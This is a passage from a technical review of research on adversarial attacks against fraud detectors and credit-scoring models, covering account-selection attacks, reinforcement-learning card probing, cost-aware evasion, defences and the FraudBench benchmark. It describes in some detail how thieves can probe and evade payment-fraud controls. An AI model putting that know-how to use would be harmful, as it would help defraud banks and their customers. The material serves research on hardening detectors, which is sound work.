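An attacker who controls several accounts must choose which to use. In *FRAUDability*, Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which customers a fraud detector protects worst. They used data on purchases made on an online shopping platform between 2010 and 2012. As in the Italian study, the attacker had broken into accounts and could see their past purchases.

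The method trains an autoencoder as a substitute detector, adds simulated frauds to known customers' histories, and records how much money the substitute lets through. A second model then learns to predict that amount from a customer's spending pattern. This prediction is the customer's *fraudability score*.

The researchers compared the 100 highest-scoring accounts with accounts picked at random. The detector under attack was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data and flags everything outside it. The attacker had the histories of 1,921 customers and used a random forest to predict the scores.

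| Kind of fraud | Passed, random accounts | Passed, chosen accounts | Stolen per random account | Stolen per chosen account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random purchases | 24% | 38% | 215 euros | 574 euros |
| Amount predicted from the history | 36% | 58% | 245 euros | 540 euros |
| Gradient-based, for most profit | 87% | 92% | 2,747 euros | 3,511 euros |
| Gradient-based, for late detection | 93% | 99% | 2,532 euros | 3,196 euros |

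Choosing which account to attack helped the crudest frauds most. The gradient-based frauds, which used iterated FGSM on the autoencoder, already evaded detection so often that choosing a better account could help them little. The amount stolen rose by 26% to 166%, and it is unclear where the abstract's figure of 54% comes from.

Customers with high scores tended to make larger and more varied purchases, at longer and less regular intervals. This makes sense because almost any purchase looks normal for someone with no fixed habits. The score also measures money, so big spenders may rank high simply because larger sums pass on their accounts.

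Doytshman and colleagues kept only customers with at least 30 purchases, which left 6,405 out of 556,256, or about 1%. The method may work less well for the other 99%, for whom both the attacker and the detector have less data. The data also had no fraud labels, so the detectors could learn only what normal purchases look like. A detector trained on confirmed frauds might be harder to evade.

The platform can compute the same scores with better data than any attacker has. It could then ask the most exposed customers for a second proof of identity or flag their payments at a lower threshold. These customers might find this annoying, since the platform would be singling them out for irregular spending rather than wrongdoing.

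### Learning from declined payments

A thief who has only the card can't use either of these methods, because both need the victim's history. *FRAUD-RLA*, which was designed for this kind of thief, uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that earned more. According to the 2023 paper, Khalid El-Awady showed in 2021 that earning the most from a set of stolen cards can be treated as a reinforcement learning problem.

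Lunghi and colleagues divide a payment into three parts:

x = (c, k, u).

Here c contains the features the thief controls, such as the amount. The features in k are fixed but known to the thief, such as card details, and those in u are hidden from the thief, such as totals computed from past payments. The detector f returns 1 if it blocks the payment and 0 if it accepts it.

| Term in reinforcement learning | Meaning here |
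|---|---|
| State | The whole payment, including the hidden part u |
| Observation | The known part k |
| Action | The thief's choice of c |
| Reward | 1 − f(c, k, u), which is 1 if the payment passes and 0 if not |

The program tries to maximise the total reward over a fixed number of payments. Each payment is a complete round of the game, with new values of k and u.

The formula does not include distance from an earlier record, so the attack needs no original transaction. FRAUD-RLA starts with arbitrary payments and learns which ones pass. Reinforcement-learning attacks on malware detectors, by contrast, must start from an existing malicious program and keep it working.

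What the program learns is a probability distribution from which it draws each payment:

c ~ N(μ(k), Σ(k)).

The normal distribution N has a centre μ and a spread Σ, and both depend on what the thief knows about the card. Suppose the thief controls only the amount, and the program starts with payments spread widely around 200 euros. If payments below 150 euros usually pass and those above 250 usually fail, the centre moves down and the spread narrows. The program then loses fewer cards but is less likely to find that payments of 800 euros also pass. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

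With several features, Σ also describes how they vary together, which matters because an amount that is normal at a luxury shop may be suspicious at a bakery. The learning method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far each update can change the distribution, so a few payments that succeed by chance don't have too much influence.

### How many cards the learning costs

The most realistic experiment used artificially generated card payments whose features have clear meanings. The detector combined a random forest or a neural network with a rule that rejected any payment with a feature value in the most extreme 10%. For comparison, the researchers tested *mimicry*, which draws payments at random from a distribution fitted to genuine ones. The table gives the share of payments that passed, counted from the first attempt.

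| Detector | Thief controls | Mimicry | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Only the payment itself | 26% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network | Only the payment itself | 33% | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Random forest | All features | 86% | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Neural network | All features | 90% | 72% | 86% | 89% |

The first two rows describe a thief who can't see or change any feature computed from the history of the card or the shop. Under these limits, FRAUD-RLA defeated the neural network but learned almost nothing useful about the random forest. The two detectors had performed about equally well in ordinary tests, missing 18% and 19% of frauds.

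A possible reason is that the history features kept the forest's decision from changing whatever the thief did, while a few features of the payment could outweigh them in the neural network. The program even did better against the network when it controlled fewer features, perhaps because it had less to learn.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how many cards an attacker needs, assuming that each failed payment uses up one card. Against the neural network, the program loses about 60 cards in its first 300 attempts and about 60 more in the next 3,700. Against the random forest, it loses about 2,880 cards in 4,000 attempts.

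Lunghi and colleagues call FRAUD-RLA the most effective attack on card-fraud detectors, which may be true for neural networks. Against a random forest that relies on payment history the attacker cannot see, mimicking genuine payments worked about as well and did not require learning from failed attempts. However, mimicry requires a sample of genuine payments, which a thief may not have.

Fraud is easier in the simulation than it would be at a bank. The detector stays the same throughout the 4,000 payments, every decision is immediate and final, and failed attempts apparently don't affect the history features of later ones. The 2023 paper listed delayed blocking and retrained detectors among the main obstacles, and this experiment includes neither.

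### Rare fraud

In another respect, the simulation may make the thief's task harder than it really is. The researchers balanced their data so that half the payments were frauds, because they reasoned that the balance doesn't directly affect the attack, but it does affect the detector. On the balanced data, the random forest had a precision of 95% and caught 82% of frauds, so it blocked about 4.3% of honest payments. If only 0.17% of payments were frauds, as in the European card data, the same detector would raise about 31 false alarms for every fraud it caught. A bank would have to set a higher threshold, and more frauds would then get through without any special effort by the thief.

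*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) adapted existing attacks to imbalanced data. According to Lunghi and colleagues' 2023 review, the paper also dealt with features that the attacker can't edit, features that can't change in small steps, and investigators who might notice an odd record. Standard attacks can fail on imbalanced data because many stop once the predicted probability of fraud falls below 0.5, and a bank's threshold may be lower. If the bank blocks every payment above 0.1, it will still block one that the attack has only brought down to 0.4.

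The review notes that the public test data, a set of German loans, is much smaller and less imbalanced than most banks' payment data. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the adapted attacks would work where one payment in 600 is fraudulent.

### Features that nobody can set

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report an attack that transferred from one fraud detector to another. They trained a logistic regression on the European card data and attacked it with FGSM, which cut the share of frauds it caught from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered frauds that evaded the logistic regression, 34 also evaded a random forest trained on the same data.

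The attack changed all 28 anonymised components, V1 to V28, by 2.2 each. Since each component is a mixture of secret features, there may be no payment that would produce the altered records. The experiment shows that the two models classify similar regions of the data as honest, but not that a thief could make payments that fall in those regions.

In one example, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53 while V28 went from −0.15 to −2.35. Fok and colleagues conclude that the attack targets the abstract components and leaves real details such as the amount nearly unchanged. But FGSM changes every feature by the same number, here 2.2, which is small for an amount of money and large for V28. The pattern comes from the units, so it doesn't show what the model is sensitive to. The paper also doesn't compare the attack with random changes of the same size, which might fool the forest too.

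Another result suggests that the attack was not working properly. Raising ε above 2.2 had no further effect, and the model still caught 56% of frauds. This shouldn't happen with logistic regression, where a larger step always lowers the score further and a large enough one gets any fraud past the model. A likely cause is rounding. If the predicted probability of fraud, p, is very close to 1, the computer may store it as exactly 1. The gradient, (p − 1) times the weights, is then zero, and FGSM leaves the payment unchanged. If this is the cause, the model is easier to fool than the paper reports.

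*FRAUD-RLA* also includes a test on the same data that assigns components at random to the controllable, known and hidden groups. When the thief controlled a quarter of the features and half were hidden, 64% of the first 4,000 payments passed the random forest and 96% passed the neural network. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that this division has no real meaning and use it to measure how success depends on the number of features under control. That use is reasonable, but the success rates don't apply to any real thief. For random forests, the 28% from the artificial payments is more informative than the 64% from real ones, because in that test the thief controlled features that a real thief could control.

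The Italian study and FRAUDability don't have this problem. Their attackers chose amounts, times and, on the shopping platform, kinds of product.

### How fraudsters behave on a live network

The fraudsters in all these experiments are simulated, but Ant International, the payment company behind the Antom transformer, has records of real ones. Han and colleagues examined 2,880 annotated payment histories from its network. Some show *evasion*, in which fraudsters change their cards, devices or timing to get past the controls. Others show *account nurturing*, or warming, in which they build up routine-looking activity before misusing an account. The rest look similar but come from honest users. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same 2,880 histories, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

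Evasion looks much like the trial and error in FRAUD-RLA. The researchers identified a cluster of 374 histories, most of them evasive or similar to evasion. When users in this cluster adjusted their behaviour after feedback, they stayed with the same merchant 95.6% of the time, and the median gap between attempts was 4.8 minutes. In the comparison group, the figures were 70.7% and 22.8 hours. In one history, the first two attempts failed and the third succeeded after the user changed card and device.

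The Antom model uses separate histories for the user, the card and the device, as well as connections between accounts. These fraudsters' earlier failures can therefore count against them even when they switch to a new card, whereas the thief in the simulation starts fresh with each one.

In account nurturing, patient fraudsters build up a payment history themselves, which contradicts the assumption that attackers can't control features computed from past payments. The tactic works for accounts they have opened or taken over, but hardly for a stolen card, because the owner may report it within days.

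Both papers plot the model's internal representations of the histories. Antom's developers report that evasion and nurturing form two largely separate groups, while *TRIDENT-Seq* reports that the groups overlap. According to *TRIDENT-Seq*, the plot gives evasive histories the same colour as honest ones that resemble them, and does the same for nurturing. Even a clean separation could therefore show only that the model distinguishes quick retries from a slow build-up, not that it distinguishes fraudsters from honest customers.

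The four-month live experiment is better evidence that the new system catches more fraud than the old one. The company randomly divided about 28 million payments among three models and allowed each to intervene in at most 0.5% of them. Both papers report the same results from this experiment, each as a test of its own model. But Antom has about 7 billion parameters and TRIDENT-Seq's encoder has 93 million, so it is hard to tell which design produced the results.

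For the first eight weeks, the models scored payments at small and medium-sized merchants without blocking any. The 0.5% of payments that the new model considered riskiest contained 29.8% of those later confirmed as fraud or disputed, compared with 7.4% for the older tree-based system. Blocking only that 0.5% would therefore have let through about 70% of the fraudulent or disputed payments with the new model and about 93% with the older one, even if attackers used no adversarial method.

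Neither paper reports a test against an attack designed to fool its model. Real fraudsters were active throughout the experiment and could have adapted, but the new model handled only about 9% of the platform's payments, so anyone probing the system would mostly have seen other models' decisions. If a single model decided on every payment, attackers could find its weaknesses more easily, and the reduction in losses might shrink.

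Fraudsters would also learn faster than the company. The system decides on each payment within a quarter of a second, so fraudsters soon know whether an attempt has worked, while the company has to wait for fraud and chargeback reports. For payments made in April and May 2026, about two thirds of these reports arrived within 30 days and 95% within 95 days.

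## Attacks limited by what they cost and earn

In the FRAUD-RLA simulation, the program earned the same reward for a 5-euro payment that passed as for a 5,000-euro one. A real thief cares about the amount and also has to pay for cards, accounts and forged documents. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, therefore measured attacks in money instead of by the distance between records. On their payment data, many attacks that worked cost less than a dollar. These results depend on prices that are partly guesses.

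### Two attackers

Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone has a price, although nobody can say whether it is a small change to a payment record. The cost c(x, x′) of turning record x into x′ is the sum of the prices of the individual changes, and a change can cost more in one direction than in the other.

A *cost-bounded* attacker has a fixed budget ε and looks for any record x′ with

f(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

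This is the usual definition of an adversarial example, except that it measures the change to the input by its price instead of its norm. Research on attacks used costs as early as 2005, but most researchers dropped them once image attacks made distance the standard measure.

A *utility-bounded* attacker also considers the gain g(x), such as the amount of the payment. The utility of an attack is the gain minus the cost, and this attacker acts only if it reaches a minimum profit τ:

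g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ.

If the attacker can't change the gain, this condition is the same as c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ. The utility-bounded attacker therefore has a separate budget for each record that grows with the money at stake. In the overdraft study, by contrast, the search itself increased the amount.

### Searching for the cheapest change

Kireev and colleagues treat the attack as a search over a graph. Each node is a possible record, and an edge joins two records that differ in one feature. The length of an edge is the cost of that change, so a path from the original record to one that fools the model shows which changes to make and what each costs. The graph is too large to build in full, so the search builds only the parts it visits. Numerical features can take only values on a fixed grid.

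At each step, the search compares the individual changes that fit within the budget and chooses the one that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. It needs the score but no gradient, so it also works on tree models.

In an invented example, a thief wants to make a payment of 200 dollars. The detector gives the payment a fraud score of 0.80 and blocks anything above 0.50. A new email address costs 5 dollars and lowers the score by 0.10. A stolen card of a different type costs 20 dollars and lowers it by 0.35, and a delivery address in the cardholder's town costs 150 dollars and lowers it by 0.50.

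| Changes | Cost | Score | Result | Profit on 200 | Profit on 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 5 | 0.70 | blocked | none | none |
| Card | 20 | 0.45 | passes | 180 | 30 |
| Email and card | 25 | 0.35 | passes | 175 | 25 |
| Address | 150 | 0.30 | passes | 50 | −100 |

For a 200-dollar payment, every attack that fools the detector is worth making. For a 50-dollar payment, the address still fools the detector, but the thief would lose 100 dollars. A cost-bounded attacker with a budget of 160 dollars would count the address as a success in both cases. A thief who wants at least 40 dollars of profit has a budget of 160 dollars for the larger payment but only 10 for the smaller one. Ten dollars covers only the email address, which doesn't fool the detector on its own, so the thief doesn't attempt the smaller payment.

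The search doesn't find the cheapest attack here. The email address lowers the score by 0.020 per dollar and the card by 0.0175, so the search selects the email first and then the card, for a total of 25 dollars when 20 would have been enough. In the experiments, the median attack cost no more than the cheapest possible one, but the average attack cost 1.8 times as much and a few cost over 100 times as much.

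### What the attacks earned

On the IEEE-CIS payments, the attacker could change three features: the device type for 10 cents, the email domain for 20 cents and the type of payment card for 20 dollars. A successful attack gained the amount of the payment. The table gives the share of correctly classified payments for which the search found changes that evaded the model, averaged over logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet.

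| Limit on spending | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 45.3% |
| 30 dollars | 56.6% |
| The amount of the payment | 56.2% |
| None | 68.2% |

An attacker with 10 dollars can't buy a card and can change only the device and the email domain. The 45% therefore cost at most 30 cents each. Cost did little to protect this detector, because almost every possible attack was also profitable.

The 68.2% in the last row is probably a mistake. All three changes together cost 20.30 dollars, so a budget of 30 dollars already permits all of them, and removing the limit should make no difference. More thorough versions of the search, which kept 10 or 100 candidates at each step, reached only about 56% without a limit.

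Profit mattered much more in a test on Twitter accounts. The search disguised 87% of accounts when cost was ignored, but only 22% when the attack had to pay for itself. The test valued each follower at one dollar, so the 22% figure means little by itself, but it shows how much the two measures can differ.

The average profit per successful attack on payments ranged from about 10 to 125 dollars, depending on the model. TabNet was the most vulnerable, with nearly every payment open to attack. Logistic regression was much harder to fool, but it classified only 62% of payments correctly even without an attack.

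The loan data came from Home Credit, a lender that released about 300,000 applications for a public contest. Kireev and colleagues assumed that an applicant could pay to change 28 of the 33 features. They set the cost of applying on another weekday at $0.10, getting a new phone number at $10, temporarily putting someone else's car in the applicant's name at $100, and getting a fake diploma at $1,000.

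Even the credit score from an outside agency, which the Lending Club studies treated as fixed, has a price here. In *piggybacking*, a person with a good record shares their credit account with the applicant for a fee. The model assumes that each round moves the applicant's score s halfway to the maximum of 1, so that raising it to s′ takes

n = log₂((1 − s) / (1 − s′))

rounds at 10,000 dollars each. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95.

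The average profit on a loan was between 400,000 and 600,000 dollars, which is a doubtful figure. The gain is the whole loan, as if the borrower repaid nothing. Home Credit is also mainly a consumer lender in Asia and eastern Europe, so the loan amounts may well be in a local currency while the prices are in dollars.

### Training against a budget

A bank can defend itself by training its model on the attacks that a given budget allows. The graph search takes seconds per record, too slow for training, so the researchers used a version of PGD that pulls each altered record back to within the budget. This version lets categories change by fractions and uses the lowest price for every change of category. To defend against utility-bounded attackers, it sets a separate budget for each record, equal to g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative.

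The simplest defence is to delete every feature an attacker could change, as in some of the contest's models. This lowers accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% on the payments and from 68.0% to 55.6% on the loans. Both datasets contain equal numbers of good and bad cases, so guessing would score 50%. Cost-aware training is useful only if its accuracy stays above 68.5% on the payments and 55.6% on the loans.

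Training with a fixed budget protected both models against attackers who spent no more than that budget, but it was much less reliable against attackers who cared about profit. On the payments, training against a budget of 30 dollars, which is enough to buy every change on the list, lowered accuracy so much that deleting the features would have been better. On the loans, fixed-budget training hardly helped, and with a budget of 4,000 dollars it raised the attacker's profit.

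Training against profit worked better. With τ set to 1 million on the loan data, it cut the attack's success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy. Only loans of more than a million have a budget above zero at that setting, so the model trains on unaltered records for all the others and loses little of what it learned from them. Against fixed-budget attackers, neither kind of training was clearly better. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend training against profit when a bank doesn't know which attacker to expect.

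All this assumes a fixed gain, but thieves can choose the amount. When the researchers let them raise it, training against profit still helped, but stricter training no longer gave reliably better protection. In the Sber study, the amount had little effect on an age model's predictions, and a thief facing a detector that behaved the same way could raise the amount.

### A defence for tree models

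This training relies on PGD, so it doesn't work on tree models. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) solved this by first training a neural network and then passing its embeddings to the trees (*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*).

1. Give each category, such as an email domain, an embedding in the network's first layer.
2. Train the embeddings on attacked records and the rest of the network on ordinary ones, in turns.
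3. Merge embeddings that have ended up very close together.
4. Train the trees in the normal way, with the merged embeddings as input.

The network learns to place categories close together when an attacker can switch between them cheaply. Once those categories are merged, a tree can't base a decision on the difference between them. The network also uses a full table of prices for each feature, so it no longer treats every email domain as equally easy to get. A Yahoo address costs 12 cents from an online shop, while an EarthLink address requires a contract worth about 50 dollars, so an expensive domain remains useful evidence that a payment is honest.

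The table gives the accuracy of LightGBM, a gradient-boosted tree model, without and with an attack. The second dataset contains applications to open bank accounts, and the third contains simulated card payments.

| Data and attacker's budget | Ordinary trees | Trees with robust embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, 10 dollars | 81.2% / 53.9% | 79.3% / 78.5% |
| Bank accounts, 1 dollar | 74.1% / 49.2% | 68.1% / 67.5% |
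| Simulated cards, 100 dollars | 83.1% / 69.9% | 79.6% / 72.5% |

On the IEEE-CIS data, the defence lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.9 points and raises accuracy under attack by 24.6 points. Only fraudsters attack in these tests, so the defence raises overall accuracy once about 7% of them do. The share is about 25% for the bank accounts and 57% for the simulated cards. These break-even points apply to data in which half the cases are fraud. Where fraud is rare, nearly all of a detector's decisions concern honest customers, and even a small loss of accuracy on them could cost more than the attacks do.

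The budgets also rule out some obvious attacks. A $10 budget is too small to buy a stolen card, and a $1 budget wouldn't cover a fake payslip, which the 2023 paper prices at about $10. Someone opening an account to commit fraud would probably spend more than $1.

### Who sets the prices

The researchers set the prices themselves, taking some from darknet shops and choosing others, such as the cost of piggybacking, only as examples. The two papers share a lead author but price income differently. In the first, each extra dollar of income costs a dollar, so claiming 20,000 dollars more costs 20,000 dollars. In the second, it costs about 10 dollars, the price of a fake payslip stating any income. This change moves income from one of the safest features to one of the least safe.

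The cost of changing the behavior that a credit score relies on can be measured. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), 1,557 people in Kenya installed an app that recorded their phone use, much as digital lenders there do to score borrowers. The researchers paid people to change one habit at a time and recorded how much it changed. For every US cent offered per text, people sent about 25 more texts a week. The same reward for each person called during working hours produced only half an extra contact.

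Some people also find it easier than others to change their behaviour. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy as people at the 10th. A single estimate of how hard each behaviour is to change leaves out this variation, and a bank's worst attackers are probably among the people who find it easiest.

Björkegren and colleagues then built scoring rules that gave less weight to habits people could easily change. When participants learned how the scoring worked, standard rules predicted 23% worse on average, while the new ones predicted about 8% worse. The team used the rules to predict things like income and pay small rewards, because financial regulations prevented it from making real loans.

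### When the prices are wrong

Kireev and colleagues argue that a bank needs only a lower limit on the price of each change, not the exact price. If the model withstands an attacker who pays less than the real price, it also withstands one who pays the full price. This argument is sound for fraud, where only the attacker changes the record, although setting the prices too low still makes the model less accurate.

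Planning for heavy manipulation fails for loans, because good borrowers adjust their applications too. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, point out that a lender who expects a lot of manipulation sets a high approval threshold and refuses good borrowers who can't afford to meet it.

They also calculate the damage in a simple case. Good and bad applicants are equally common, and their scores follow two bell curves with standard deviation σ, each centred a distance m from the midpoint between them. If the lender misjudges by d how far applicants can move their scores, accuracy falls from Φ(m/σ) to

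½ [Φ((m − d)/σ) + Φ((m + d)/σ)],

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With m = 2σ, a lender with the right prices is correct 97.7% of the time. An error of one standard deviation lowers this to 92.0%, and an error of two lowers it to 75.0%. Mistakes about cheap features do the most harm. If a change costs 10 cents instead of the expected 20, the attacker can go twice as far for the same money, while a 10-cent error on a 100-dollar change makes no difference.

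Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also prove that any error in the relative prices, however small, can make a rule that is perfect under the assumed prices do no better than guessing under the true ones. This is a worst case that requires data constructed to fit the error. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a rule based on prices double the true ones had a squared error of 10.8, compared with 1.9 for a rule based on the right prices and 3,961 for one that ignored manipulation. They chose that simulation to show standard methods failing, so the advantage over ignoring manipulation will usually be smaller, but rough prices are probably better than none.

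### Finding an attack once and using it again

The prices cover the changes to a record but not finding out which changes succeed. The graph search queries the model thousands of times. Even 1,000 queries would cost 20,000 dollars if each were a real payment that used up a 20-dollar card. That equals the profit from 160 attacks at 125 dollars each, so the search would be profitable only if the thief could reuse its results.

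Reusing one combination of changes seems plausible on the IEEE-CIS data, where a thief can change only three features and could try the same popular device and email domain on every payment. Kireev and colleagues searched separately for each record, so they don't report how often one combination works on many records. The frauds that Fok and colleagues carried over from one model to another don't help answer this, because nobody can put a price on changes to anonymous components.

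The cost of using FRAUD-RLA can be roughly estimated, because what it learns from one card helps with the next. If each card costs 20 dollars, the cards it lost in 4,000 attempts come to about 60 cents for each payment that passed the neural network and 51 dollars for each one that passed the random forest. At the higher cost, a thief could still profit from payments of 200 dollars but would lose money on payments of 50. A detector can therefore make small frauds unprofitable even if it lets more than a quarter of attempts through, as long as each failure costs the thief a card.

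### Newer studies that count money

Few recent studies use prices in this way. The CaFA attack, which Djilani and colleagues describe as cost-aware, is judged by how many features it changes and by how much. Baviskar reports a rise in expected loss, which doesn't measure what an attacker earns.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (2025) attacks models that detect fraud in company accounts, trying to raise reported earnings and lower the fraud score at the same time. In about half of the company-years tested, a company could inflate its earnings by as much as 200% while its fraud score fell by 15% on average. The altered accounts would still have to get past an auditor, and the study doesn't estimate what that would cost.

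*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) compares the cost and gain of attacking trading programs built on language models. Writing a false news item costs less than a cent, and each program that acts on it places orders worth about 16,000 dollars. But an attacker who trades ahead of those orders earns only about 10 dollars per program, so the attack earns much only if many programs read the same feed. Trading ahead also requires capital and a brokerage account. The study's attacker has neither, so it can't profit this way.

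## FraudBench: how the test design changes the verdict

Kireev and colleagues limited attackers by money instead of distance. FraudBench, a benchmark Zeng and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps one small distance limit and varies how the test treats the rules that real records obey. They ran the same attack on the same loan-scoring network in four ways. When the attack ignored the rules and they discarded invalid loans afterwards, an average of 3.7 changed decisions on valid loans remained. When they built the rules into the attack and froze the features a borrower can't change, the average was 2,832. The order in which a tester applies the rules strongly affects the result, but the larger figure doesn't show how many bad loans an attacker could get approved.

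### Four datasets and three models

| Data | Records | Fraud or default | Model inputs | Frauds or defaults in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European card data | 284,807 | 0.17% | 30 | about 10 |
| IEEE-CIS payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | 537 | about 410 |
| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20% | 188 | about 5,400 |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 75 | about 160 |

The last column reflects the test design. To save computing time, the researchers drew 10% of each dataset and set aside a fifth of that for testing. This left about ten frauds in the European card test set, so the ranking of a single fraud can change the result substantially. Even without an attack, the network's PR-AUC on these data averaged 0.683 with a standard deviation of 0.189 over three runs. Because the components are anonymised, nobody can write rules for them, so this dataset serves only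 as a control on which filtering should change nothing.

The three models are a neural network with two hidden layers, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from the neural network, XGBoost and a logistic regression. Each main result is an average of three runs with different random seeds.

### One attack in four versions

The main attack is CAPGD, the gradient-based attack from the Lending Club tests. It takes ten steps and can change each input by at most ε = 0.1. Numerical features are measured in standard deviations, so if loan amounts have a standard deviation of $9,000, the attack can raise or lower an amount by up to $900.

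One update rule covers all four versions:

xᵗ⁺¹ = R( Π( xᵗ + m ⊙ Δᵗ ) ).

Δᵗ is the attack's proposed step, and m is a list with a 1 for each feature the attacker may change and a 0 for the rest. Multiplying them entry by entry (⊙) cancels the forbidden changes. Π brings the result back within the budget, and R corrects any rule violations.

- *Unconstrained*: there is no repair, and the attack may change everything.
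- *Filtered*: the test takes the records from the unconstrained attack and discards those that break a rule.
- *C1*: the attack repairs the record after every step but may still change everything.
- *C2*: the attack repairs the record after every step and leaves the frozen features alone.

On the loans, R recalculates the monthly instalment from the amount, interest rate and term. On the IEEE-CIS and Sparkov payments, it repairs categories, which the model receives as a row of zeros with a single 1. For a row z, the repair sets

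zⱼ = 1 if zⱼ is the largest entry, and zⱼ = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the columns stand for Visa, Mastercard and American Express, and the card is a Visa, (1, 0, 0). The attack might turn this into (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), and the repair turns it back into (1, 0, 0). With a budget of 0.1, the original category's value can't fall below 0.9 and no other can rise above 0.1, so the repair always restores the original. No attack within this budget can change a category, which affects the results on payments.

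FraudBench calls the attack in its first two versions unmodified CAPGD, but CAPGD in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* penalises broken rules and recalculates the instalment at every step. The filtered test therefore uses a weaker attack, and C1 restores part of what was missing.

### From 4 changed decisions to 2,832

The table gives the network's PR-AUC, followed by the number of valid changed decisions.

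| Test | Lending Club loans | IEEE-CIS payments | Sparkov payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | 0.433 | 0.626 |
| Unconstrained | 0.105 / 3.7 | 0.075 / 0 | 0.005 / 0 |
| Filtered | 0.306 / 3.7 | 0.433 / 0 | 0.626 / 0 |
| C1 | 0.105 / 2,071.0 | 0.079 / 93.7 | 0.440 / 17.0 |
| C2 | 0.105 / 2,832.3 | 0.412 / 4.3 | 0.501 / 13.0 |

Zeng and colleagues warn against concluding from the filtered results alone that a bank's network is almost immune to attack. Filtering measures how many records from a careless attack happen to be valid, and a more careful attacker would produce valid records from the start. On both payment datasets, no altered record survived the filter, yet the filtered score is exactly the score without an attack. The program apparently replaced the discarded records with the originals, which would mean that the filtered test on these datasets involves no attack.

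The 0.105 on the loans is even worse than it looks. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of positive cases, here 0.20. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, showed that the measure can't fall to zero. If π is the share of positive cases, the lowest possible value is

1 + (1 − π) · ln(1 − π) / π,

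which is 0.107 for π = 0.20. The published figure is slightly lower still, presumably because of the way the program computes the area. So the attack reversed the ranking almost completely, and nearly every borrower who repaid looked riskier than nearly every defaulter.

FraudBench alters the records of both good and bad borrowers and, like the Sber study, counts a changed decision in either direction. This includes approvals turned into refusals, which real applicants would not seek. If the attack worked equally often on both groups, about 2,270 of the 2,832 changed decisions would be refusals of good borrowers and about 570 would be approvals of bad ones. The paper doesn't report the actual split or the number of loans attacked, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the count.

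### Why freezing features has opposite effects

Freezing features raised the number of valid changed decisions on the loans from 2,071 to 2,832, although it left the attacker with fewer options. Dividing each number by its share of all changed decisions gives the total number of changed decisions, which helps explain the increase.

| Data | C1: all changed decisions | C1: valid | C2: all changed decisions | C2: valid |
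|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | about 2,830 | 2,071 | 2,832 | 2,832 |
| IEEE-CIS payments | about 200 | 94 | 4 | 4 |

On the loans, the attack changed practically the same number of decisions with and without the frozen features, but freezing them made more of the altered loans valid. Under C1, 77.6% of the altered loans obeyed all the rules, and under C2 all of them did. C1 repairs the instalment, but the attack can still push the number of open accounts above the total number of accounts. Freezing both numbers prevents this.

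Freezing also raised validity on the IEEE-CIS payments, from 45.3% to 100%. C1 repairs only the categories in this dataset, but the rules also forbid negative amounts and counts, and any reduction makes a count of zero negative. However, freezing cut the number of changes that fooled the network from about 200 to 4.

For a linear model, the effect of freezing is easy to calculate. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j, the attack can move the score by at most

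ε · Σ mⱼ|wⱼ|,

so only features that are both mutable and important to the model add much to the attacker's reach. In an invented model with 100 features, each with a weight of 0.2, an attack with ε = 0.1 moves the score by up to 2.0 if every feature is mutable, by 1.2 if 60 are, and by 0.1 if five are. A record 0.5 away from the threshold changes sides in the first two cases but not in the third. The loans resemble the case with 60 mutable features, and the IEEE-CIS payments resemble the one with five.

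Zeng and colleagues explain their results in the same way. The loan network relies on features that borrowers control, while the payment network relies mostly on features that only the institution controls. This is probably right for the loans, but it may be only part of the reason for the payments, because the attack could not change any categorical features. Kireev and colleagues got about 45% of IEEE-CIS payments past their models by changing only two such features, the device and the email domain. The frozen features may therefore matter less than the result of 4.3 suggests, and a test that allowed categorical features to change could give a much higher count.

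In the unconstrained test on Sparkov payments, most of the network's apparent weakness came from impossible categories, such as a payment that was nine tenths groceries and one tenth travel. These records have only 11 original fields, so most of the network's 75 inputs are category columns. The unconstrained attack lowered PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.005, about what random guessing would give. When the categories were restored after each step, PR-AUC fell only to 0.440.

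### Does the borrower set the interest rate?

Under C1, the attack may change a loan's interest rate, which Lending Club sets and an applicant can't edit. The rate is probably very informative to the model, because a lender offers low rates to people it already considers safe. Lowering the rate in effect falsifies the lender's own assessment of the borrower.

It is unclear whether C2 prevents this. FraudBench gives loan amount, income, purpose and term as examples of what a borrower may influence, and credit-bureau records and the platform's internal features as examples of what a borrower can't. The interest rate should belong with the internal features, but the paper doesn't name it there or print the full list. It also describes the instalment repair as using the current interest rate, which would be necessary only if the rate could change. Anyone can check this in the public code. Checking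 is easier in TabularBench because every dataset comes with a file that marks each column as mutable or not, according to the *Datasets* page of its documentation.

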